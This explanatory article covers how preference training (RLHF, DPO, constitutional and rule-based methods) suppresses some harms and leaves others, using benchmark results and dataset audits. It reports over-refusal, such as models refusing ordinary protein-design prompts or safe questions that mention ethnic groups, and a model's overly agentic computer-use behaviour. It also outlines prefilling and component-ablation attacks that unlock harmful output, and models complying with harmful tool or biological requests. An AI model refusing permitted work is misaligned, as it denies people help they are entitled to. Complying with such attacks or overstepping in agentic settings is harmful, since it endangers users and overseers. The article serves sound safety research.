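# Why preference training suppresses some harms thoroughly and leaves others intact

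## What is preference training, and what counts as suppressing a harm?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers turn it into a chat model in stages. In one of the later stages, preference training, they adjust the network using judgements of which of two answers is better. Companies use this training, among other things, to stop models from helping with crimes, insulting people or giving dangerous advice. Some harmful answers almost disappear after training, while the model gives others nearly as often as before. Explaining this difference requires knowing what the training changes and distinguishing harms it reduced from harms that were already rare.

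### From raw text to a chat model

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the network to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast quantity of text. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts and computer code, as well as slurs and fraud scripts, because the text contains all of these. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample prompts, and the network learns to imitate them.

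Writing good answers is slow. Judging between two answers is often easier, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out, and preference training takes advantage of that. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used it to turn its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT:

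1. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts.
2. For another set of 33,000 prompts, the model produced between four and nine answers each, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each with one prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one.
3. The team trained a reward model on these pairs. This is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward.
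4. The chat model then answered 31,000 further prompts with no human labels at all. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model of step 1.

Human judgement enters the last step only through the reward model. If the contractors never compared answers about a particular harm, the reward model still scores those answers, but only by extrapolating from the comparisons they did make.

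### What the training optimises

The usual link between rewards and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers to the same prompt have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would change no prediction, because predictions depend only on the difference between rewards. A reward therefore measures an answer only relative to other answers to the same prompt, and has no absolute meaning such as "safe".

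With the reward model fixed, the developer looks for the chat model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, usually the fine-tuned one. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has drifted from it. To compute it, take the logarithm of the factor by which each answer's probability has changed, and average over the answers the new model gives. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the model could move toward answers on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or end up repeating a few high-scoring ones.

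This problem has an exact solution:

$$\text{new probability of } y \;=\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\; e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

For a given prompt, the new probability of answer $y$ is the starting model's probability of $y$ multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, then divided by the sum of these products over all possible answers. The division makes the probabilities add up to one.

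Suppose the starting model helps with a phishing request 80% of the time and otherwise declines, and let $\beta$ be 1. If declining scores three points higher than helping, preference training multiplies the odds of declining by about 20, and the model then helps 17% of the time. With a six-point gap, it helps 1% of the time. With no gap, preference training leaves the figure at 80%.

Even ideal training can leave a harm intact if the reward model gives the harmful and harmless answers similar scores, either because raters overlooked the harm or because they disagreed about it. In real training, the objective averages only over the training prompts, so the model's behaviour on other prompts depends on how far the learned changes carry over.

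### Doing without the reward model, and without the human rater

Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the third formula, which gives the best model for a given reward, to express the reward in terms of that model. An answer's reward equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore train the language model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. Each update makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so, and is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

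DPO has the same objective as RLHF, so it also depends on the model's starting probabilities. One practical difference that matters for harms is that DPO learns from a fixed list of pairs, whereas the reward model in RLHF also scores new answers that no rater has seen.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a language model, guided by around ten written principles (the "constitution"), instead of human raters for every judgement about harm. A model trained only for helpfulness first answered prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful output. It then criticised each answer against a principle and rewrote it, repeating this several times, and the team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, the fine-tuned model gave two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI rater used a principle to pick the better one. The team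 trained a reward model on these AI choices combined with human judgements of helpfulness, then continued as in RLHF.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) argues that a principle such as picking the less harmful response leaves the AI rater to decide what harm is. The OpenAI team instead split a safety policy into true-or-false statements, such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer contains judgemental language". An AI grader checked each statement, and its weighted scores were added directly to the reward during reinforcement learning. The underlying reward model was trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, with no unsafe requests, so the rules had to supply the safety signal. The rules covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm.

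Current recipes combine these parts in different ways. When Anthropic announced a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, it wrote that it uses the document at several stages of training and that Claude itself produces training data from it, including rankings of possible responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes an open recipe that starts with supervised fine-tuning, continues with DPO, and ends with reinforcement learning in which fixed rules, such as a check of a mathematical answer, replace the reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026) collects no new human labels and instead uses an existing open reward model to score the chat model's answers to 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference pairs from Anthropic. In this arrangement, a blind spot in one reward model can pass to chat models whose developers had no contact with the raters.

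### Suppression as a difference

Researchers usually sort harmful prompts and answers into harm categories. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses 19, from endangering national security to animal abuse. A model's harmful response rate in a category is the share of test prompts in that category that it answers harmfully. Suppression is the fall in that rate from before preference training to after it, measured on the same prompts.

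Measuring suppression requires the rate of harmful answers before preference training as well as the rate after, but the earlier rate is easy to leave out. Suppose a model helps with 90% of fraud prompts before training and 15% after, and gives harmful answers to 12% of prompts about extreme dieting before and 10% after. Training lowered the fraud rate by 75 percentage points and the dieting rate by only 2. The dieting rate was already low before training, so comparing only the final rates would make dieting look like the better-trained category.

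Real measurements can produce the same reversal. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, took three chat models from which others had stripped the built-in safeguards, trained each on about 7,400 preference pairs with standard DPO, and tested them before and after. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model ought to refuse, the harmful response rates were:

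| Model | Before | After | Suppression (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 90.0% | 28.9% | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.3% | 35.2% | 50.1 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 74.2% | 17.8% | 56.4 |

Yi's final rate of harmful responses is well below LLaMA's, although it fell by less. An AI judge rated the responses. It agreed with human annotators on 93% of a sample of 200, and 13 of its 14 errors were harmful answers rated safe, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher.

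Base models vary just as much in their starting points. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with pretraining alone, Llama-3-8B refused 48% of a set of harmful prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. The pretraining text also matters. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports a harmful completion rate of 44% for an ordinary base model and 11% for one pretrained on safer data, before either had any safety tuning.

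The "before" model could be a base model or one trained only for helpfulness. The two can give very different suppression figures because, as Bai and colleagues observed, training for helpfulness tends to make a model more willing to go along with harmful requests. The helpful-only model in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) gave harmful answers to 94.2% of test prompts, and almost any safety training looks powerful compared with a baseline like that. A suppression figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the baseline model and that model's rate of harmful answers.

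The starting rate also limits how far a rate can fall. In the phishing calculation, a reward gap of three points took the harmful share from 80% to 17%. The same gap applied to a starting share of 10% leaves about 0.6%, a fall of only 9 percentage points. A small fall from a low starting rate may mean that training had little effect on the harm, or only that there was little to remove, and comparing the rates before and after training usually shows which.

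The refusal rate, the share of test prompts that a model declines, should be measured separately from the harmful response rate because either can change without the other. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training models on the safety of their outputs, so a model may respond to a malicious request by redirecting the user to something safe and useful. A test that counts only refusals as successes would score that response as a failure. The refusal rate also includes over-refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

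Safeguards outside the model can also make it harder to tell what training has suppressed. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in responses to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. Updates to the system prompt, the instructions that a product places before each conversation, largely fixed them. Someone who tested only the finished product could mistake that improvement for an effect of training.

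### Three ways a harm stays in place

In the most familiar case, a user asks for something harmful and the model supplies it. Most of the figures above count such cases, which a tester can detect by sending the request and reading the reply.

A model can also do harm when it answers an innocent request, if its own judgement is harmful. An employer can have a legitimate reason to ask for a ranking of job applicants, but a ranking biased against one group still harms people. A test based on refusals misses this harm because the model has no reason to refuse the request. InstructGPT was an early sign that preference training can reduce toxic language without measurably reducing bias. Ouyang and colleagues found that it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but did not improve significantly on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two tests of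 social bias.

Finally, a model may behave well in conversation but act harmfully in settings its training did not include, especially when it operates software instead of only writing text. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) tested safety-tuned chat models on harmful requests to use software tools, phrased to look benign. On the strictest measure, no model refused more than 25% of them. Additional DPO on such cases helped most models, but the best still failed to refuse two-thirds. Average refusal rates were about four times as high as the strict rates, but many attacks still succeeded some of the time. Models sometimes also act harmfully without being asked to. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a low overall rate of misaligned behaviour, comparable to its predecessor's, but showed an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings". The company judged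 the increase too small to affect its decision to release the model.

### Suppressing a behaviour and removing the knowledge

A model that no longer explains how to make a poison may still contain the explanation. Rafailov and colleagues describe preference training as selecting desired behaviour from a model's wider knowledge. For example, a model should be able to recognize a misconception that half the population holds, but it should not assert that misconception in half of its answers on the subject. Their formula multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that is never zero, so a harmful answer can become extremely rare but not impossible.

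Experiments show that models can refuse to produce harmful text that they are still able to produce. In 2024, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* presented evidence that safety training often relied on a shortcut in the first few tokens of a reply. Forcing base models to begin with the opening words of a refusal closed much of the safety gap between them and safety-trained models. Kumar and colleagues forced their DPO-trained models to begin each reply with the first 20 tokens of a known harmful answer, and the models then produced harmful text in 34% to 60% of cases. Yu and colleagues switched off a set of components in base models amounting to less than 1% of the parameters. Refusals nearly disappeared, and compliance with harmful requests rose from between 33% and 48% to between 88% and 91%, which suggests that even a base model may be able to fulfill requests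 it refuses.

Removing knowledge takes other methods. One is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that 6.9-billion-parameter models built this way withstood 10,000 steps of malicious retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. However, according to the survey, a model without the knowledge may still look it up through a search tool. Another method, from *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), is to train the model so that hazardous knowledge collects in particular parts of the network, which the developer removes before public release.

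A company that has suppressed a behaviour without removing it can usually bring it back deliberately. For its July 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested biological capability on several snapshots of the model and on a "helpful-only" version with the harmlessness safeguards removed, and took the highest score as its estimate of the model's capability. A helpful-only version can also serve as a baseline for measuring suppression if someone runs the same harm prompts on it and on the version with safeguards.

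## How unevenly do trained models handle different harms?

The broadest recent comparisons of harm categories test only finished models. They show how unevenly these models handle different harms, but without a baseline they cannot show how much of the unevenness came from preference training. Most also count refusals, which are easier to recognise than harm.

### Fourteen harm categories

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent the same 200 prompts to 12 models from six developers, and also to four of those models with extended reasoning switched on, for a total of 16 model setups. About two-thirds of the prompts came from SORRY-Bench and the rest from logs of real chatbot conversations. A classifier, Llama Guard 3, sorted the prompts into 14 harm categories with 10 to 25 prompts in each. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each reply complied fully, partly or not at all.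 Its verdicts matched those of human coders on 95 of 100 test replies.

Overall, 77% of replies were non-compliant, meaning they did not do what the prompt asked. The pooled non-compliance rate was about 95% for violent crimes, 92% for sex-related crimes and 91% for suicide and self-harm, but only 47% for specialised (financial, medical or legal) advice. The table shows the average rates across the 16 models for eight of the categories.

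| Category | Prompts | Average non-compliance | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 12 | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 15 | 91% | 71% | 100% |
| Hate | 24 | 78% | 65% | 91% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 25 | 77% | 46% | 92% |
| Sexual content | 25 | 71% | 40% | 88% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 10 | 71% | 38% | 100% |
| Defamation | 13 | 70% | 17% | 100% |
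| Specialised advice | 10 | 47% | 20% | 80% |

The models had similar non-compliance rates for violent crimes, with 15 percentage points between the highest and lowest, but for defamation the gap was 83 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's non-compliance rate was 92% for violent crimes and 17% for defamation, while Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning complied with none of the defamation prompts.

The ranking does not follow severity. Models complied more often with prompts about child sexual exploitation than with prompts about privacy or intellectual property. The source of the prompts may partly explain this. Of the 25 on child sexual exploitation, 17 came from chat logs, where people may write more vaguely, whereas all ten on intellectual property came from SORRY-Bench. Li and colleagues also excluded replies that a provider's own filter had blocked, which removed 19 of Gemini's 200 and six of Claude Opus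 4.6's. If a filter catches the worst prompts in a category, excluding them overstates how often the product complies. This could explain Opus 4.6's 50% compliance rate on indiscriminate weapons.

With ten prompts in a category, one prompt moves a model's rate by ten points, so small differences between categories mean little. The gap between violent crimes and specialised advice is more reliable because it appears in all 16 models, but the 47% still comes from only ten requests.

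### One field, nineteen models

Developers can also differ widely over a single kind of harm. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 protein-design prompts. The prompts form 47 sets of three, and within each set only the protein changes: an ordinary human protein (benign), one from a dangerous or high-priority pathogen (borderline), and a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls (dual-use). One set asks for a molecule that binds to a human growth-factor receptor, then to a tuberculosis protein, then to a staphylococcal toxin. Each model answered every prompt five times, and AI judges classified the replies.

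| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

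Overall refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. These rates are a poor guide to how well a model tells dangerous requests from ordinary ones. The team measured that by subtracting each model's refusal rate on benign prompts from its rate on dual-use prompts. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 79 points, and Kimi K2.6, which refused almost everything, scored about 4. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 23, down from 67 for Opus 4.6. It refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and 21 of them concerned ordinary human proteins.

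Refusal rates vary widely even within "protein design". For ordinary human proteins, the four Claude models tested refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of requests to redesign an enzyme.

These figures describe a service and not necessarily the trained model behind it. Almost all Claude refusals (99.8%) had the same reason label, "safety policy". Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals followed a few standard templates, possibly produced by a filter outside the model.

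Models from the same developer can differ just as much. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) gave 18 models pictures of written harmful instructions, 100 in each of 12 harm categories, with the request "Describe the image." Across all categories, GPT-5 refused 2.8% of the time and GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the time. Both refused less than 1% of the time on matching pictures of harmless text, so the harmful wording accounts for GPT-4.1's refusals.

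### Are refusal rates similar after all?

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., January 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, seems to reach the opposite conclusion about categories. It compared published refusal rates for 20 older models on AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark whose categories follow regulations and company policies. It described the rates as "broadly similar" across four categories: self-harm, hate, sexual content, and violence and extremism.

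That description fits some of the 20 models better than others. Claude 3 Sonnet's four rates lie within 18 points of each other. An early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 90% of self-harm prompts and 42% of prompts for sexual content. Averaging over the models in each study, and picking out GPT-4o because both studies tested it, gives this comparison:

| Harm | AIR-Bench, 20 models | Li and colleagues, 16 models | GPT-4o on AIR-Bench | GPT-4o in Li and colleagues |
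|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 75% | 91% | 81% | 93% |
| Hate | 69% | 78% | 68% | 83% |
| Sexual content | 53% | 71% | 50% | 76% |
| Violence | 53% | 95% | 49% | 100% |

The two sets of results are about equally uneven on these four harms, with the highest and lowest averages 21 points apart on AIR-Bench and 24 points apart in the newer study. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the comparison on AIR-Bench left out specialised advice and defamation, where the newer study found its lowest rates.

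The results for violence are harder to reconcile, since it has the highest rate in one study and shares the lowest in the other. Newer models cannot fully explain this, because GPT-4o shows the same reversal, although the two studies may have used different versions of it. The taxonomies differ, and "violence and extremism" could include milder requests than "violent crimes". The prompts probably differ in severity too, because Li and colleagues kept only those that Llama Guard had labelled unsafe, which would tend to remove ambiguous ones.

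Differences between judges are another possible cause. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used two AI judges to classify the replies of 21 open-weight models. Across models, the judges' figures for refusals of harmless prompts had a correlation of 0.990, but their figures for harmful answers had a correlation of only 0.356. One judge classified 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to toxic prompts as harmful, and the other classified 1.12% as harmful. The judges disagreed mostly about partial help and answers that opened with a warning. A study that counts such replies as refusals will make a model look safer than a study that counts them as compliance.

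These causes can't be separated using the published averages alone. Running the AIR-Bench prompts on the newer models, with the same judge for both sets, would show how much of the difference comes from the prompts.

### Weighting by how often people ask

A refusal rate also gives no idea how many harmful requests get through in practice, because people ask for some things far more often than others. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of prompts that a model does not refuse by the share of real requests that fall in the category:

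$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

They took prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million logged conversations with ChatGPT. For Claude 3 Haiku the calculation gives:

| Harm | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unrefused requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
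| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by about 4 points, but the weighted figures differ by a factor of nearly ten. For self-harm and sexual content, the weighted figures differ by a factor of about a thousand. Raising the refusal rate for sexual content by one point would remove 593 unrefused requests per million, far more than refusing every remaining request about self-harm and hate would. The weighting doesn't change the order of the models within a category.

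The calculation assumes benchmark prompts are typical of what users ask, and WildChat's users may not be typical either. It also weights every unrefused request equally, although an answer that helps someone kill themselves is much worse than an explicit story. Yu and colleagues therefore add severity as a third factor when they estimate expected harm.

In simulated mental health conversations with American teenagers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time when the scenario involved a suicide attempt that caused injury. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the estimate used a 59% share of teenage use for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude. The burden figures are estimates of exposure, not counts of injured people.

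Weighting failures by how often people ask for each harm helps a company decide which remaining failures to fix first. It doesn't show whether preference training caused them, because a harm that training strongly suppressed can still account for the most bad answers if enough people ask for it.

### When a refusal is the wrong target

In some categories, refusing every request would be a fault. Llama Guard's definition of specialised advice covers any response that contains financial, medical or legal advice, as well as responses that wrongly present dangerous things as safe. It therefore includes a careful answer about drug interactions that tells the user when to see a doctor. The other 53% of replies, which gave at least part of what the user asked for, could include both reckless answers and good ones, and the figure doesn't distinguish between them.

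The "unsafe" label on other test prompts is also open to dispute. The coded examples that Li and colleagues gave their AI judge include refusals to write a tweet in favour of legal abortion and an email promoting atheism. Many people would count both refusals as failures of the model.

A high refusal rate also doesn't mean that a model responded well. In the suicide and self-harm category, about 40% of refusals described the request as wrong, although British clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude towards people who harm themselves. But 39% of refusals across all categories gave some safer information in place of what the user wanted. These replies, which safe-completion training encourages, count the same as a bare "I can't help with that."

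Ren and colleagues treat most refusals in DUAL-Bench as over-refusals, because describing a picture of the words "how to make a bomb" does not explain how to make one. Their preferred reply describes the image and warns about its content. The best model, GPT-5-Nano, did this for 12.9% of the harmful images.

Al Hasan and Biswas found essentially no correlation (−0.032) across their 21 models between how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it gives harmful answers, which suggests that refusing and avoiding harm are different skills. On OR-Bench, which has both harmless and toxic prompts, Airavata-7B refused 41% of the harmless ones and still answered 12% of the toxic ones harmfully. Qwen-2.5-7B was below 1% on both measures.

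*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) uses human ratings to compare how two generations of models answered 726 adversarial prompts. The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors and gave more answers that raters judged harmful. Different numbers of raters scored the two generations, which may account for some of the change.

### Which harms are still there?

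The 47% for specialised advice, Gemini's 17% for defamation and GPT-5's 2.8% on DUAL-Bench show only that models refused less often. A test can show that a harm survived only if it uses requests that no harmless answer could satisfy, or if a judge checks the answers for harm.

Weidener and colleagues built a small test of the first kind. In 15 further prompts, they openly asked for a usable procedure to make a dangerous biological agent or toxin more harmful, and gave no medical or defensive purpose. They keep the wording private. Each model received every prompt five times, for 75 replies per model.

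Two models that rarely refused protein-design prompts on the main benchmark responded very differently to 75 openly harmful requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 7.8% of the protein-design prompts but 96% of the harmful requests, so its low rate on the benchmark reflected a willingness to help with research. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.4% of the protein-design prompts and only one of the harmful requests. Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.2 also refused one harmful request each.

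The missing baseline hardly matters for those three models, because if a model declines only one request in 75, training cannot have raised its refusal rate on these prompts by more than about one percentage point. A program classified the replies by looking for refusal phrases near the beginning, and nobody reported whether the answers would have worked. The results therefore show that the models are still willing to help, but not how dangerous that help is.

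Al Hasan and Biswas provide evidence of the second kind, since their judges looked for harmful content. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave harmful answers to 30% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, compared with 0.3% for Llama-3-8B. DeepSeek-R1-7B therefore still produces some harmful content, but we can't tell how much training removed without knowing its earlier rate.

Their results also vary within a single category. On ToxiGen, a set of hateful prompts about different groups, most models gave harmful answers less than 1% of the time. Airavata-7B's rate was 4% overall and 9% for prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest for any model and group. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Al Hasan and Biswas suspect that safety training data contain many examples about prominent racial and religious groups and few about disability, but did not examine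 the data.

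## What do rater guidelines make visible, and what do they leave out?

The judgments raters contribute to safety training data depend partly on their instructions. Raters tend to mark a harm consistently when the instructions name and describe it, but otherwise each rater relies on intuition. Mu and colleagues report that some annotators ranking answers about self-harm for OpenAI favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country.

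Raters can disagree even when they have a written policy. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compares the rules that individual annotators seemed to follow with the rules behind the official labels. Some annotators had misunderstood the task and judged the whole conversation instead of the model's reply. Others marked replies as unsafe for deflecting a harmful request or asking a follow-up question about one. The official labels counted both kinds of reply as safe, but the policy did not clearly settle either case. Clearer instructions would fix the misunderstanding, but for the other disagreements someone needs to decide whether such replies are safe and write the decision down.

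People can also disagree about how to apply a rule that looks precise. For that reason, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) defines a rule's ambiguity as the disagreement that would arise when different people use it to classify concrete actions.

### Raters without a definition of harm

Anthropic largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was harmful when it collected its Helpful and Harmless data, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). This data is the source of the HH-RLHF pairs that developers still use. For the harmlessness data, a worker tried to provoke the model, saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The other reply became the chosen answer in the preference pair, and the conversation continued from the harmful one.

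Anthropic's researchers vetted workers by how well they wrote, without checking whether they agreed on labels. They identified the most prolific workers, about 20 people who produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' on 320 samples, and the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Honesty was an exception, because Anthropic told workers that "lying isn't helpful". The team presumes this is why its models became somewhat more honest. But it did not expect workers to check facts, and they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. The instruction helped less with broken links, which workers would have had to click to discover, than with faults they could see.

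### What the workers counted as harmful

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the data in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, after developers had used them to train more than 200 models. A clustering algorithm sorted the workers' attacks into ten main topics: racist language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, offensive language, sexual content, privacy, violence, drugs and "irrelevant". The irrelevant prompts include a question about whether time flows only forward. One worker asked the model what it would write in alphabet soup, while others asked about bestiality and violent crimes. The data have no severity labels, so all these prompts count equally in training.

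None of the ten topics is specifically about suicide, defamation or bad professional advice, although some may include examples of these. These gaps alone can't explain how current models behave, since the models rarely comply with prompts about suicide and self-harm, and developers now train on much more than this data set.

The auditors then read the answers that the workers had chosen as less harmful. They developed three labels using 400 conversations and applied them to a random sample of 4,200, a tenth of the harmlessness data.

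| Label | Share of preferred answers | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Declines for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Nonsense, a repeated question, a failure to understand, a request for more information |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Does what the attacker wanted, or insults a minority, but less badly than the alternative |

Only one person labelled each conversation, and someone else could have labelled some borderline cases differently. Anthropic's collection method probably raised the harmful share, since each conversation continued from the worse reply. Anthropic recommended that others mostly let workers steer conversations in a beneficial direction.

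A harmful "chosen" answer can still be useful in a preference pair, because the model can learn that the rejected answer is worse. But developers usually fine-tune a model to imitate the chosen answers before running DPO, so the model learns from the harmful and nonsensical ones as if they were good examples.

### How a group's name became a reason to refuse

Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older base models to see what models learn from the data. They chose these models because they had not been through extensive safety training. They trained three versions of each: one on the helpfulness data only, one on the full data, and one on the full data minus every conversation whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They tested the models on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that look dangerous.

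| Model and training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, helpful only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large, full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 Large, identity terms removed | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B, helpful only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B, full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B, identity terms removed | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B, helpful only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
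| OPT 2.7B, full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B, identity terms removed | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The workers had no definition of harm, yet their choices taught all three models to refuse many unsafe prompts. But the figures overstate how well the models learned to refuse, because a program counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". The fully trained GPT-2 used "sorry" in 20% of its outputs, sometimes to say that it had not understood the question. The workers had rewarded that behaviour in the 44.5% of unhelpful answers.

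Removing the identity terms lowered refusals of safe prompts for GPT-2 and OPT but not for Pythia. It also lowered refusals of unsafe prompts for all three, so these averages alone don't show that identity terms caused the over-refusal.

In a second, more direct test, the auditors put each of the 50 identity terms into the same 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination, giving 2,500 prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the safe prompts for "African American" and 88% for "Hispanic", but 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Training on the filtered data lowered refusals for almost every term.

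The mix of prompts is the likely cause. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data, where workers were trying to provoke the model, while "young" and "American" appeared more often in the helpfulness data. Racist language was one of the things the workers thought of, though nobody had told them that mentioning a minority was harmful, and there were too few ordinary questions about the same groups to balance it. The resulting model gives worse service to people who mention certain groups, a harm that no rater was looking for.

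The audit also bears on the common excuse that making a model safe requires making it less helpful. Half of 100 influential papers citing Anthropic's work mention this trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. The two goals do sometimes conflict, since a fully helpful model would explain how to kill someone. But refusing a harmless question because it contains the word "Hispanic" makes a model less helpful without making anyone safer.

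### The case for leaving harm undefined

Anthropic made this choice because its team expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. Workers can recognise a cruel reply without being able to define cruelty, and if they are given a checklist, they may overlook harms that aren't on it. The team also hoped that diverse examples and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make the data as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked data set. The range of topics, from pranks to privacy, gives this some support.

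Chehbouni and colleagues reply that the vagueness caused problems later, because it grouped harms that need different remedies, such as privacy leaks and social bias, and gave trivial attacks the same weight as serious ones. Anthropic's own figures also weaken the case for relying on a crowd, because they show that about 20 people supplied most of the data.

Diversity is a stronger reason to give workers freedom in writing prompts than in judging replies. A developer can let workers attack a model however they like and still give them definite criteria for comparing its replies.

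### From a written rule to a score

At the other extreme, the policy Mu and colleagues used for OpenAI's rule-based rewards assigns a kind of response to each type of request. A request for malware gets a brief refusal, a message from someone who is suicidal gets an empathetic one, and a request to classify a hateful sentence gets a full answer.

For each of the true-or-false statements that spell out the policy, the grader model estimates the probability that it holds for a given answer. A program combines these estimates into probabilities for five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed content". The total reward for the answer includes a weighted sum of all these probabilities:

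$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from the ordinary reward model, each $\phi_i$ is one of the grader's probabilities and $w_i$ is its weight. The team found the weights by generating four answers to each prompt, for example one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one that complied. It then adjusted the weights to make each better answer outscore each worse one by at least a point.

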